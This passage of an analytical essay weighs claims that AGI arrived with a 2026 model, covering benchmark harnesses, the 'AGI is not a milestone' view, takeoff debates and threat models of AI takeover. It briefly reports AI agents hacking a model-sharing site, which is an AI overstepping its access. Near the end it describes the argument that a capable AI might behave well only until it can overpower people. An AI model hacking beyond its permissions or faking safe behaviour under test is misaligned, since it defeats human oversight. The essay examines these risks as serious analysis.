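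OpenAI's leaders didn't agree on how to talk about AGI. On the day of Huang's post, the company's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Chief executive Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

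Neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test, so it is hard to say what would prove them wrong. Brockman told Stratechery that the new ability that impressed him most was Astra's operation of software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. This lets Astra use programs for which nobody has written a special connection. That is a good reason to think Astra can attempt more kinds of work than its predecessors, but it doesn't show how often Astra succeeds.

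People who think AGI is already here therefore disagree about when it came. If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right, AGI had already existed for three years and Astra only improved it. Astra scored 61 on one broad index of model ability, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. Anyone who dates AGI to Astra needs to explain why that model scored no higher than its predecessor.

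### One model, two scores

The most impressive evidence for Astra was its result on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's test. In each game, the player has to explore, work out how things behave, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public with no special skill at puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

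The scores differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and memory). Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations. Memory mattered more than reasoning effort here, since Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its effort set to "none", far above its best score under the standard harness.

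Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had used the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score is still about eight times Sol's. OpenAI knew by July how much the harness mattered, since it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

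The standard harness is better for comparing models, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should succeed under it. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human players didn't forget their earlier thoughts between moves. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure even after AI learned to finish the games.

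ARC Prize nevertheless doesn't call Astra an AGI. Its definition of AGI follows Chollet's idea of intelligence, and these games cover very few of the skills that people can learn. Their rules never change, chance plays no part, and each has a definite goal. ARC Prize said at the test's launch that a full score wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't change the standard after Astra met it. Nvidia also built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, so if a full score were enough, Opus 5 would be an AGI too.

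### The other proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which promotes research on general intelligence, compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that no test for AGI has general acceptance. It gives these results:

| Test | Result for Astra |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% |
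| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% |
| Turing's imitation game | None, only evidence from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | None, only evidence from earlier GPT models |

A machine passes the Lovelace Test if it creates something that its designers can't explain from its design. The Society adds that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed aspects of general intelligence. Older proposals include Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, something a language model can't attempt without a robot.

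The Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem within days of the AGI claims, but a stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra only helped formalize and check it. This distinction matters when judging a claim about one system, but less when asking what AI in general can do.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she doesn't believe Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. Her reason counts equally against saying that Astra *isn't* AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said that Astra must fail at some trivial things an eight-year-old can do, a claim that is easier to test.

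### The abilities that critics find missing

Marcus called Huang's announcement "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. He referred instead to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had chosen for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. They agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Seven of the tasks are things many skilled people can do, or come close to doing:

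- follow the plot of a new film
- do the same with a new novel
- quickly learn almost any new video game
- write accurate short biographies
- write legal briefs without invented cases
- produce long programs without bugs
- translate written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The other three are to write books good enough for a Pulitzer, write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel, all with little or no human help. Forrester, a consultancy, complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The pass mark of eight supports this, since a system that did all seven ordinary tasks perfectly would still fail, as would nearly every human being.

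By November 2026 AI had clearly made progress on the list. After the Riemann proof, translating proofs for a computer to check no longer looks like a serious obstacle. ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence that models can learn new games, though its games are much simpler than commercial ones. Accuracy is more doubtful, since in September Artificial Analysis still measured a 51% hallucination rate for Astra on its knowledge test. It would be hard to argue that any model had done eight of the ten.

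In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus admitted to being impressed. He had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbols to represent the world, and Astra wrote itself compact symbolic notes about how each game worked. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and expected plenty of failures on open-ended tasks, whose answers are hard to check. That objection still held in November, when the research group Epoch AI found that none of six recent models met its standard for employees on any task from Epoch's own work. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' complaint that models struggle with long tasks has held up less well, since the evaluator METR found that public models succeed half the time on some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours.

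Joscha Bach, who helped to start AGI research, told Musser that the missing ability is efficient learning. He thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer simple questions. His criticism still applied to November's models, which learned from far more text than any person reads. Astra's performance in the games shows that a trained model can learn something new from very little experience, but a run cost about $19,000. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each they finished, so people were cheaper unless the set holds more than a thousand games. But Bach's standard is a system that is more compact than a human, has read far less and reasons much better. People don't meet that standard, so it can't be a requirement for human-level intelligence.

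Another possible gap is learning that continues after training. Brockman's interviewer at Stratechery suggested that a model might have to keep learning to count as AGI. Brockman replied that it doesn't matter whether a system stores what it learns in its weights or in written notes, as long as it adapts to what its users need. He was surprised by how well notes had worked. Astra's two scores suggest that notes alone still leave out a lot, at least when the model has to choose what to write down.

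Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first point is a weak objection to calling Astra AGI, because most definitions require only human-level ability. The Navier-Stokes and Riemann proofs had already made the second doubtful in mathematics by November, though neither was the work of Astra alone, and people had posed both problems long before. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, thinks the main remaining gap is inventing new concepts and research programs, and the next version of ARC Prize's test will focus on it. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes a harder test that Demis Hassabis proposed, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it comes up with general relativity.

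## The view that AGI is not a milestone

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor think it hardly matters whether a model like Astra counts as AGI. They made their case in "AGI is not a milestone", a May 2025 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, when commentators such as the economist Tyler Cowen were calling OpenAI's o3 model AGI. Their argument is meant to apply even to very capable AI. They imagine a future version of o3 that always finds the right web page and can download any program it needs, including a chess engine that would make it superhuman at chess. They accept that this system would arguably be AGI, but think it would still fail at many real jobs.

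Narayanan and Kapoor mainly compare AGI with the atomic bomb. Building the bomb made sense as a milestone because nobody could doubt that it had exploded, and because its use had immediate effects. They argue that AGI has neither property.

### Why nothing changes on the day

Definitions of AGI refer to a system's effects on the world, its inner workings or its behavior in tests, and the AI Snake Oil essay argues that each kind has a flaw. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its effects, as machines that outperform people at most valuable work. But whether an AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, so no laboratory test can settle the question. Inner workings, such as a real grasp of cause and effect, are very hard to observe, and machines have passed behavioral substitutes like the Turing test without having the abilities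 those tests were meant to detect. Test scores are easy to observe, but developers can raise them without making a system more useful.

A trial could get around such a ban by comparing the AI's designs for experiments with those of hospital staff. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no trial reproduces the complications of real work. This objection is more convincing for running a ministry than for translating contracts. But even good trials would give a separate date for each job rather than a single date for AGI.

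*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that the effects of AI arrive slowly. It distinguishes the invention of new methods, innovation in products that use them, adoption by particular users, and diffusion through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit. Electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread. Even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged under 3% a year, and that growth transformed the world because it continued for so long.

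Software shows how a fast tool can have a modest effect. In Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, coding and debugging make up perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest includes finding out what customers want, testing, and taking responsibility for the result. If a share s of a job becomes k times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

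1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

With s = 1/3 and k = 10, that is about 1.43. Even if coding took no time, the factor would be only 1.5.

People also adapt. When machines take over a task, it becomes cheap and workers move to tasks that machines don't yet do, so the work that counts as "most economically valuable" keeps changing. One of Narayanan's examples is translation. AI came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, but the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable.

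On this view, a declaration of AGI therefore gives nobody a reason to act. A business would still have to find out whether a product works in its own offices. A government racing to build AGI couldn't tell when it had won. Its rivals would catch up within months, and so short a lead would matter little if the benefits took decades to arrive. The argument against racing depends heavily on the technology being adopted slowly. If a few months' lead could bring a large military or economic advantage, the race would make more sense.

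This view does not require AI to stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn that readers who came round to their view because GPT-5 was disappointing may not have understood it.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea, common among people who fear AGI, that nobody can control an AI beyond a certain level of ability. They base this on a distinction between **capability**, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and **power**, the ability to change one's surroundings. A model that drafts payment instructions for an accountant to approve has the same capability as one that can send the money itself, but much less power. People decide how much power to give a system, so they could keep a very capable one under supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have good reasons to do this, with regulation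 where those reasons are too weak.

Their example of the confusion is Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's definition of "powerful AI". It begins with abilities such as proving unsolved theorems, then adds ordering materials and directing experiments, which a system can do only if somebody lets it.

The distinction is useful, but capability and power aren't independent. Breaking into computers is a capability, and a system that has it can gain access that nobody meant to give it. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* mentions that in 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The incident shows that keeping control gets harder as systems become more capable, though one incident doesn't show that people can't keep it. People can miss this growing difficulty if they rely on the slogan "capability is not power".

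Narayanan has since refined the position in the July keynote, where he distinguished four things that people conflate: AI that builds its own successor, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argued that none implies any other. For example, an AI that redesigned itself overnight would still have to wait years for the results of a clinical trial. He agreed that AGI is already here in one sense, because today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without getting any better. The remaining obstacles, such as regulation and unwritten professional knowledge, are outside the laboratory.

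In September Narayanan made an exception for full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI in a closed loop. He wrote that this is where the balance of control between people and machines can break, and he considers it a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computation used in training. This seems to conflict with the 2025 essay, which rejected the idea of a critical point for human control. The two can be reconciled, since the loop closes only when people stop supervising it, and that is a decision about power. But if they couldn't reverse the decision, it would still be a turning point. The 2025 essay also allowed that self-improvement might cause sudden changes, and called for early warning systems. Narayanan's view that *AGI* isn't a milestone therefore leaves open that something else might be. The title of his October interview on The Ezra Klein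 Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), still emphasizes the distinction between intelligence and power.

### Four events with one name

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks "AGI" was a useful term when every system did one narrow task, because it pointed toward something broader. In a 2026 essay, she compares the concept to a cloud, which looks like a single object from far away but not from inside. Current systems are inside it, since they satisfy some people's definitions and fall far short of others'. Narayanan, who credits Toner with similar points, compares the situation to sailing to Hawaii. One name for all the islands is enough until the ship gets close and the crew has to choose where to land.

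Toner recommends that anyone who expects AGI to change everything should say which event would do it. She suggests four:

- **Fully automated AI research**, which could make progress feed on itself.
- **Humanlike adaptability**, which could cause permanent mass unemployment, because machines could learn new jobs as readily as the people they displaced.
- **Self-sufficiency**, when AI no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else, and could therefore do without them.
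- **Moral status**, when AI becomes conscious or deserves moral concern for some other reason.

A government adviser in 2027 might naturally expect adaptable AI to come first, then learn to do AI research, then learn to run power stations and factories, and only much later, if ever, have feelings. The following timeline, with invented dates, is just as coherent.

| Year | What happens | What is still missing |
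|---|---|---|
| 2029 | AI does all AI research | It learns an unfamiliar office job more slowly than a new employee |
| 2034 | Some AI companions become able to suffer | They are mediocre at most work |
| 2041 | AI adapts to new work as well as people do | People still run the mines and repair the machines |
| 2060 | AI can maintain its own power and chip supply | Nothing on Toner's list |

Automated research could come early because computers can score many of its results. Moral status may depend on feeling and have little to do with skill, which is why people worry about hurting mice but not calculators. Self-sufficiency could come late because mines and chip factories take years to build. If the adviser's government promised a basic income "when AGI arrives" and treated the first event as AGI, it would start paying twelve years before AI could adapt to new work as people do. If it waited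 for the last event before regulating AI research, the rules would come thirty-one years late.

However, Toner's list shows only that the events are distinct, not that they will be far apart. If automated research quickly produced the other three, all four might happen within a year or two, and a single date for "AGI" would be a reasonable approximation. Automated research may also be getting closer. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate, made with substantial uncertainty, that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI assistance. Even then, self-sufficiency might lag behind, because faster research doesn't speed up physical processes such as the setting of concrete.

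### Human level and blurred boundaries

Human level is an arbitrary point on the scale of ability, just as the speed of a horse is an arbitrary speed. Nothing special happened to engine design when cars became faster than horses, but it mattered a great deal to horses because cars could take over their work. Human level may matter for the same reason, and also because humans currently do most of the work of improving AI. But employers choosing between a person and a machine care about price and reliability as much as ability, so machines would start to replace people at different times in different jobs.

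Narayanan adds that the human level of ability changes over time. He thinks that in most tasks, a lack of learning and tools limits people far more than biology does, so a modern person would seem superintelligent to a visitor from the ancient past. AI is another such tool, and the relevant comparison is between AI working alone and people working with AI. He believes people working with AI can stay ahead. Chess is a discouraging precedent, since teams of a person and a program used to beat programs alone, but the person now adds practically nothing.

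Even when people agree on a definition, its boundary can be blurred. Suppose AGI means being able to do the great majority of 1,000 listed office tasks. An ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap then has a modern version:

1. A system that can do none of the tasks isn't AGI.
2. If a system that can do n of them isn't AGI, one more task doesn't make it AGI.
3. So a system that can do all 1,000 isn't AGI.

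The conclusion is plainly false, but the second step looks right for every n. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the argument. Timothy Williamson holds that an exact boundary exists, perhaps at 837 tasks, but nobody can know where it is. Kit Fine proposed that a vague statement is true only if it is true for every reasonable way of drawing the line. Suppose reasonable lines run from 700 to 950 tasks, and AI passes 700 in 2027 and 950 in 2033. On Fine's account, it is then true that AGI arrived between 2027 and 2033, but it is not true of any single year that AGI arrived then, because some reasonable lines give a different year.

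Sam Altman made a similar concession in a 2024 interview quoted by Scientific American. He no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time", and expected people to disagree about the month or even the year it arrived, though they could still all agree on the decade. The Turing test is likewise a crucial threshold that machines won't pass on a single day, according to a passage quoted by a reader of AI Snake Oil, because people define it differently.

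Vagueness therefore rules out an exact date for AGI, but it does not show that AGI is unreal, just as it does not show that pandemics are unreal. A change with a vague boundary can also be fast. Twilight is equally vague everywhere, but it lasts under half an hour at the equator and for weeks near the poles. If AI went from 700 tasks to 950 in three weeks, disagreement about the exact day would be a poor reason to deny that the change was sudden.

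### The test of September 2026

The launch of Astra came close to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about declarations. Siegler relates that when reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". No regulator had to respond either. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the American government's review of new models is voluntary and doesn't amount to clearance, and that Europe has no check before release.

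The declaration itself changed very little, as they had predicted, but this supports their view less than it seems to. The word "AGI" had lost its force in OpenAI's contract because people renegotiated the contract, so the declaration's lack of effect was partly a choice. And someone who expects real AGI to have sudden effects will say that Astra isn't real AGI.

The claim is also more plausible about declarations of AGI than about abilities. If a model can find serious flaws in banking software, banks have a reason to act immediately, whatever its maker calls it. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, since people can notice that ability without the concept of AGI. But it means that when a model in the laboratory crosses some threshold of ability, even one that isn't AGI, that can be urgent news for people outside.

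Narayanan's judgments about what AI can do seem less secure than his judgments about its effects. In July 2026 he said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, except perhaps in a few cases in narrow fields. He offered explanations for this but called them hypotheses that still needed testing. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is evidence against him, though mathematics may be one of the narrow fields he had in mind. The proof doesn't weaken his argument about diffusion, because a result in number theory doesn't change how institutions such as hospitals are organized.

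### When AI does the work of adopting AI

The history of earlier technologies may be a poor guide to AI. Electric motors couldn't redesign factories to use them, but AI might be able to connect itself to a company's old databases, write the training course for staff and draft the application to the regulator. The blogger theahura goes further in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), arguing that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can learn everything people do, including managing other AIs. He says he has yet to hear a reason why it can't. Developers can pay people to record themselves doing a job, then train AI on the recordings.

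*Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry worth about $10 billion that already hires experts to turn their jobs into practice environments for AI. A specialist in cross-border company buyouts, for example, might supply realistic documents, spreadsheets and a standard for judging success. AI agents now help build these environments, which speeds up the transfer of knowledge that Narayanan expected to be slow.

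Narayanan answers that some knowledge exists only inside working organizations. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he says AI can learn to handle unusual cases without programmers coding each one, but often has to learn them by doing real tasks for real organizations. In the same conversation, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asks whether better models might learn from areas where data is easy to collect and apply that knowledge where it is hard to collect. If they could, much of the speed limit on AI progress would disappear. 80,000 Hours treats the gap between tidy tasks and messy ones as one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI, and describes experiments that put AI managers in charge of a real cafe and a real shop.

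The evidence so far mostly favors Narayanan. He reports that at many companies AI now writes nearly all the code, yet they ship software only moderately faster and still need engineers. His team also measured reliability separately from accuracy. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a company could safely give it those. If it instead fails at random 30% of the time, it would complete five tasks in a row only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Over roughly two years of models, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. But these findings describe the systems of one period and don't show that reliability has to stay low.

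As a rough illustration, suppose an industry needs ten years to adopt a technology, with six years for technical work and retraining and four for trials, legal approval and winning the public's trust. If AI made the technical work and retraining ten times faster but didn't speed up the rest, adoption would take 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 years. Adoption would still take years, but not decades. New companies that start with AI in most roles could move faster still, since they have nothing to reorganize.

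Diffusion is also least of an obstacle to the automation of AI research, the first event on Toner's list. A company that automates its own research can adopt the technology without persuading hospitals, courts or other firms, so slow diffusion elsewhere gives little reassurance about what happens inside the laboratory.

### Gradual change and the point of no return

Gradual change can still become irreversible. A power company might, for example, let AI run a little more of its grid each year and not replace the 5% of its remaining human operators who retire annually. If running the grid by hand takes at least half of the original staff, the company loses that ability in the fourteenth year, when the share remaining falls from 51% to 49%. It can then no longer switch the AI off without a blackout, even though the AI may be no more capable than it was the year before.

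In *Beyond the AGI Spectacle*, Shehu expects AGI to arrive as people gradually hand over decisions to systems they can no longer check or override, so that we recognize the boundary only after crossing it. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Shehu expects no obvious day of arrival, but for a much more worrying reason.

The distinction between capability and power doesn't remove this danger. Thousands of companies and governments decide how much power to give AI, and each has its own reasons to hand over a little more, so the total can grow without anyone choosing it. Later arrival doesn't remove the danger either. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher whose median date for full automation is 2040, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects superintelligence in 2027, disagreed about how well AIs that vastly outnumber and outthink people would treat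 humans. Erdil's later date only gives people more time to prepare for that situation.

Narayanan takes gradual loss of control seriously. He warns of a "dependence spiral" in which people use AI for tasks they haven't mastered and then lose what little skill they had. He wants people to keep enough points of oversight in any automated process. The power company could do this by continuing to train operators and having them run the grid by hand for a few days each year. It would have to start these exercises well before the fourteenth year, while they still seemed like a waste of money.

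## The view that there is a critical threshold

Some people expect AI to pass a turning point that changes everything, perhaps after years of smooth improvement. Some of them think AI lacks one last ingredient, and some think general intelligence is all or nothing. Others have in mind the point at which AI could do without people, or defeat them. If people instead lose control of AI gradually, there may be no single day on which everything changes.

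### The missing piece

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everybody. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the book's website, compares AI to a nuclear chain reaction. A uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. If each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation, 1,000 neutrons become 1,000 × kⁿ after n generations. After 1,000 generations, practically none are left if k is 0.99, but there are about 21 million if k is 1.01. An engineer can raise k from 0.99 to 1.01 by adding a little more uranium.

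Yudkowsky and Soares think something similar happened to our ancestors. A human brain has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's and no special module for engineering. It has a more developed prefrontal cortex and some different wiring, but the main difference is that it is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually over many generations, yet humans can now do things far beyond chimpanzees' abilities, such as travel to the moon.

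Proponents of the threshold view don't know which change in human evolution was decisive. It may have been communication, abstract thought, or several abilities that all had to be good enough at once. For AI, the missing ability might be long-term memory, learning on the job, or building better AI.

Suppose a long project succeeds only if five abilities all work, and an AI has four that work 99% of the time and a memory that works 10% of the time. It completes about 10% of its projects. If its memory also reaches 99%, it completes about 95%. Improving one ability produces this large gain, but the gain comes only as fast as the memory improves, which might take developers five years.

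Size alone doesn't seem to be enough to cross the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and an unofficial estimate puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion. That growth equals five or six successive increases, each proportionally as large as the difference between a chimpanzee's brain and ours. The models became much more useful, but no single increase separated one model from the rest the way humans differ from other apes. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the next threshold may need an entirely different design and a decade of research.

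They also say their main conclusion doesn't depend on any of this. "Thresholds don't matter all that much, in the end," they write, and neither does a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid rise to superintelligence. Their argument requires only that AI keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses us. Thresholds are a reason to act early, because the last part of the journey may be very short. So refuting the ape analogy would show that people may get more warning, but not that they will be safe.

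### Continuity and culture

In the best-known reply, *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will make it first. A slightly worse version of a superintelligence would already transform the economy. If it is worth raising a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could merely transform it.

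Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, but it is slow only by comparison. He predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year (2^(1/4) − 1), far above anything in history. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* points out that continuous change can still be steep, like the face of Mount Everest. In the Tom Davidson model it describes, AI goes from 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

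Christiano answers the ape analogy by arguing that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and offspring, not usefulness, so their usefulness could stay near zero for millions of years and then rise sharply as a side effect. Developers select for usefulness at every step. If general reasoning helps, they will accept a slow, expensive and rather poor version of it, so it will appear early, in a weak form.

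In a discussion with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky goes through this essay passage by passage. He accepts that every invention has precursors but denies that those precursors have a proportional share of its effects. The Wright brothers' prototypes didn't fly 80% slower than the Flyer, and no currency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas had a tenth of its transactions a year earlier. Evolution also changed rather few genes in apes and produced a creature that could master chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, though it had selected for none of them. Yudkowsky concludes that designs that open up many fields at once must exist, whatever evolution was selecting for, and that AI developers might come across one. He thinks Christiano's reply about the apes doesn't refute this.

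Events since 2021 have favored Christiano on the order in which things arrive, since language models were useful and fairly general for years while remaining worse than people at many jobs. Yudkowsky had left room for this, saying that if GPT-3 counted as such a precursor, the clock had already started. World output is still growing far more slowly than 19% a year, so the forecast itself remains untested. Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, criticized Christiano's reply but moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff.

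Culture also weakens the ape analogy. A person who grew up alone in a forest couldn't build a rocket, however good their brain. People with essentially modern brains lived for hundreds of thousands of years with hardly any technical progress, so the larger brain can't have been enough. Much of the later gain came from knowledge that people passed on to each other. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* adds a reason why the ability to pass on knowledge could appear late and then matter so much. Evolution rewards only what helps an animal's fitness now, and the first traces of culture may not have helped. AI developers, by contrast, want usefulness, which culture provides.

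Language models learn from what people have written, so they had the benefit of human culture from the start. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that, for this reason, language and science may not be thresholds for AI. They can still argue that some other ingredient is missing. Yudkowsky also notes that people can't enlarge their brains a hundredfold, while a company with a working AI can buy a hundred times as many chips.

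### Universality

David Deutsch expects a jump for a different reason. He thinks the ability to explain the world is either universal or absent, like the ability to compute.

Logic circuits are an example of such a jump. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. No circuit made only of these gates, however large, can turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, because changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. But with one more type of gate, the NOT gate, an engineer can build a circuit for every logical function. Similarly, a computer with the right small set of basic operations can do what any other computer does, if it has enough time and memory.

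Deutsch applies this to minds by arguing that brains are universal computers, so they can run any program, apart from limits of speed and memory that technology could remove. He also argues, following the philosopher Karl Popper, that people create explanations by guessing and then criticizing their guesses, and that this process can be applied to any subject. Deutsch (2019) concludes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, "Hence human brains can think anything that AGIs can." In *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he predicts that AI will come "in a jump to universality, starting from something much less powerful". In his view, a machine can get gradually better at imitating people without getting any closer to that jump.

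On this view, AGI is certainly possible, but today's methods aren't approaching it. Developers set a testable objective and train a program to meet it, a technique that Deutsch says "will have to be dropped". An AGI would choose its own objectives. If it were told to play chess, it might refuse, invent another game, or play for the most interesting position instead of a win. A test of disobedience would be paradoxical, because a program would pass by doing what it was told. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Siskin summarizes a talk in which Deutsch said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, and that AGI is inevitable but shows no sign of being imminent.

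Deutsch expects a sharper threshold than Yudkowsky but fears it much less. He thinks faster hardware will speed up human thought too, and that AGIs will be people who need rights and an upbringing more than restraints.

Deutsch's account of training fits chess programs better than it fits language models. He wrote in 2019 that all the effort that had made AIs more capable had gone into narrowing what they could consider. Since then, models trained on text about nearly everything have become broader. Training against objectives has also produced systems that helped to find new mathematics. Deutsch could reply that people chose the problems. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he agrees with Sam Altman that a future GPT-8 would be convincing if it solved quantum gravity and explained why it had picked that problem.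 If a model trained in the usual way did this, he would have to give up his claim that this kind of training must be abandoned.

Commenters on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* object that a truly universal computer needs infinite memory, which no brain has. This isn't decisive, since a laptop has finite memory and is still universal for most purposes. Their better objection is that computing something is different from understanding it. A small child could follow the rules of Boolean logic without knowing what they were for. She might understand them with a better brain, but that wouldn't show that she can understand them now.

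In *David Deutsch*, Patel asks Deutsch whether American adults who scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey could have invented quantum computing. More than a fifth of adults scored at that level, and some of them can't find the expiry date on a driver's license. Deutsch says they could have, if they had grown up with the right ideas, because what they lack is "software". Patel replies that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQs. Deutsch suggests that parents and others may respond to some unknown trait the twins share. That is possible, but he offers no evidence for it. Patel also describes a cat that worked out how to open a door by jumping onto the handle, which looks like a small amount of creativity. Deutsch attributes it to a very sophisticated inherited program.

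Even if universality is all or nothing, as Deutsch argues, reaching it need not change much at first, and he might be wrong to think anyone would notice it. Universal computers became important only over the decades after early machines such as ENIAC, as they got faster and cheaper. Deutsch himself says that prehistoric people were already universal explainers, but that their cultures suppressed new ideas so thoroughly that almost nothing changed for thousands of generations.

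### An AI population that could survive alone

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra used her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to propose a milestone that doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence, which is a completely self-sufficient AI population. This means a set of AI systems, with their chips, power stations and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Toner's four events include nearly the same milestone.

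To pass this test, AIs would have to repair buildings and power lines, mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new data centers. Eventually they would need new science to get around shortages. They would also need robots in place to do the work. A system that could run a power station through robots wouldn't qualify if there were no robots and people still did the work. Cotra thinks AIs would be in place no more than a couple of years after gaining the abilities, because the AI industry is lightly regulated and eager to automate itself. She thinks a self-sufficient population of AIs might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

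Cotra chose self-sufficiency as the milestone because AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would soon break down themselves. But she points out that AIs might take over earlier and keep people alive, persuading or forcing them to do the physical work. Someone who waited for self-sufficiency before taking precautions could therefore act too late.

She also expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few people still helping are essential. Stockpiles would make this harder to tell. If AIs had ten years' worth of spare chips, their survival would depend on whether they could learn to run a chip factory in that time, which would be hard to check in advance. Self-sufficiency is a much clearer idea than AGI, but it probably won't have an exact date either.

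### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's argument about safety concerns the time when AI first becomes able to overpower humanity. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". The fullest version is Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He reasons roughly as follows:

1. At some point AI will be able to kill or disempower everyone if it tries.
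2. Until then, every safety experiment uses AI that can't do this.
3. A capable AI can tell which situation it is in, so good behavior before that point may not continue after it.
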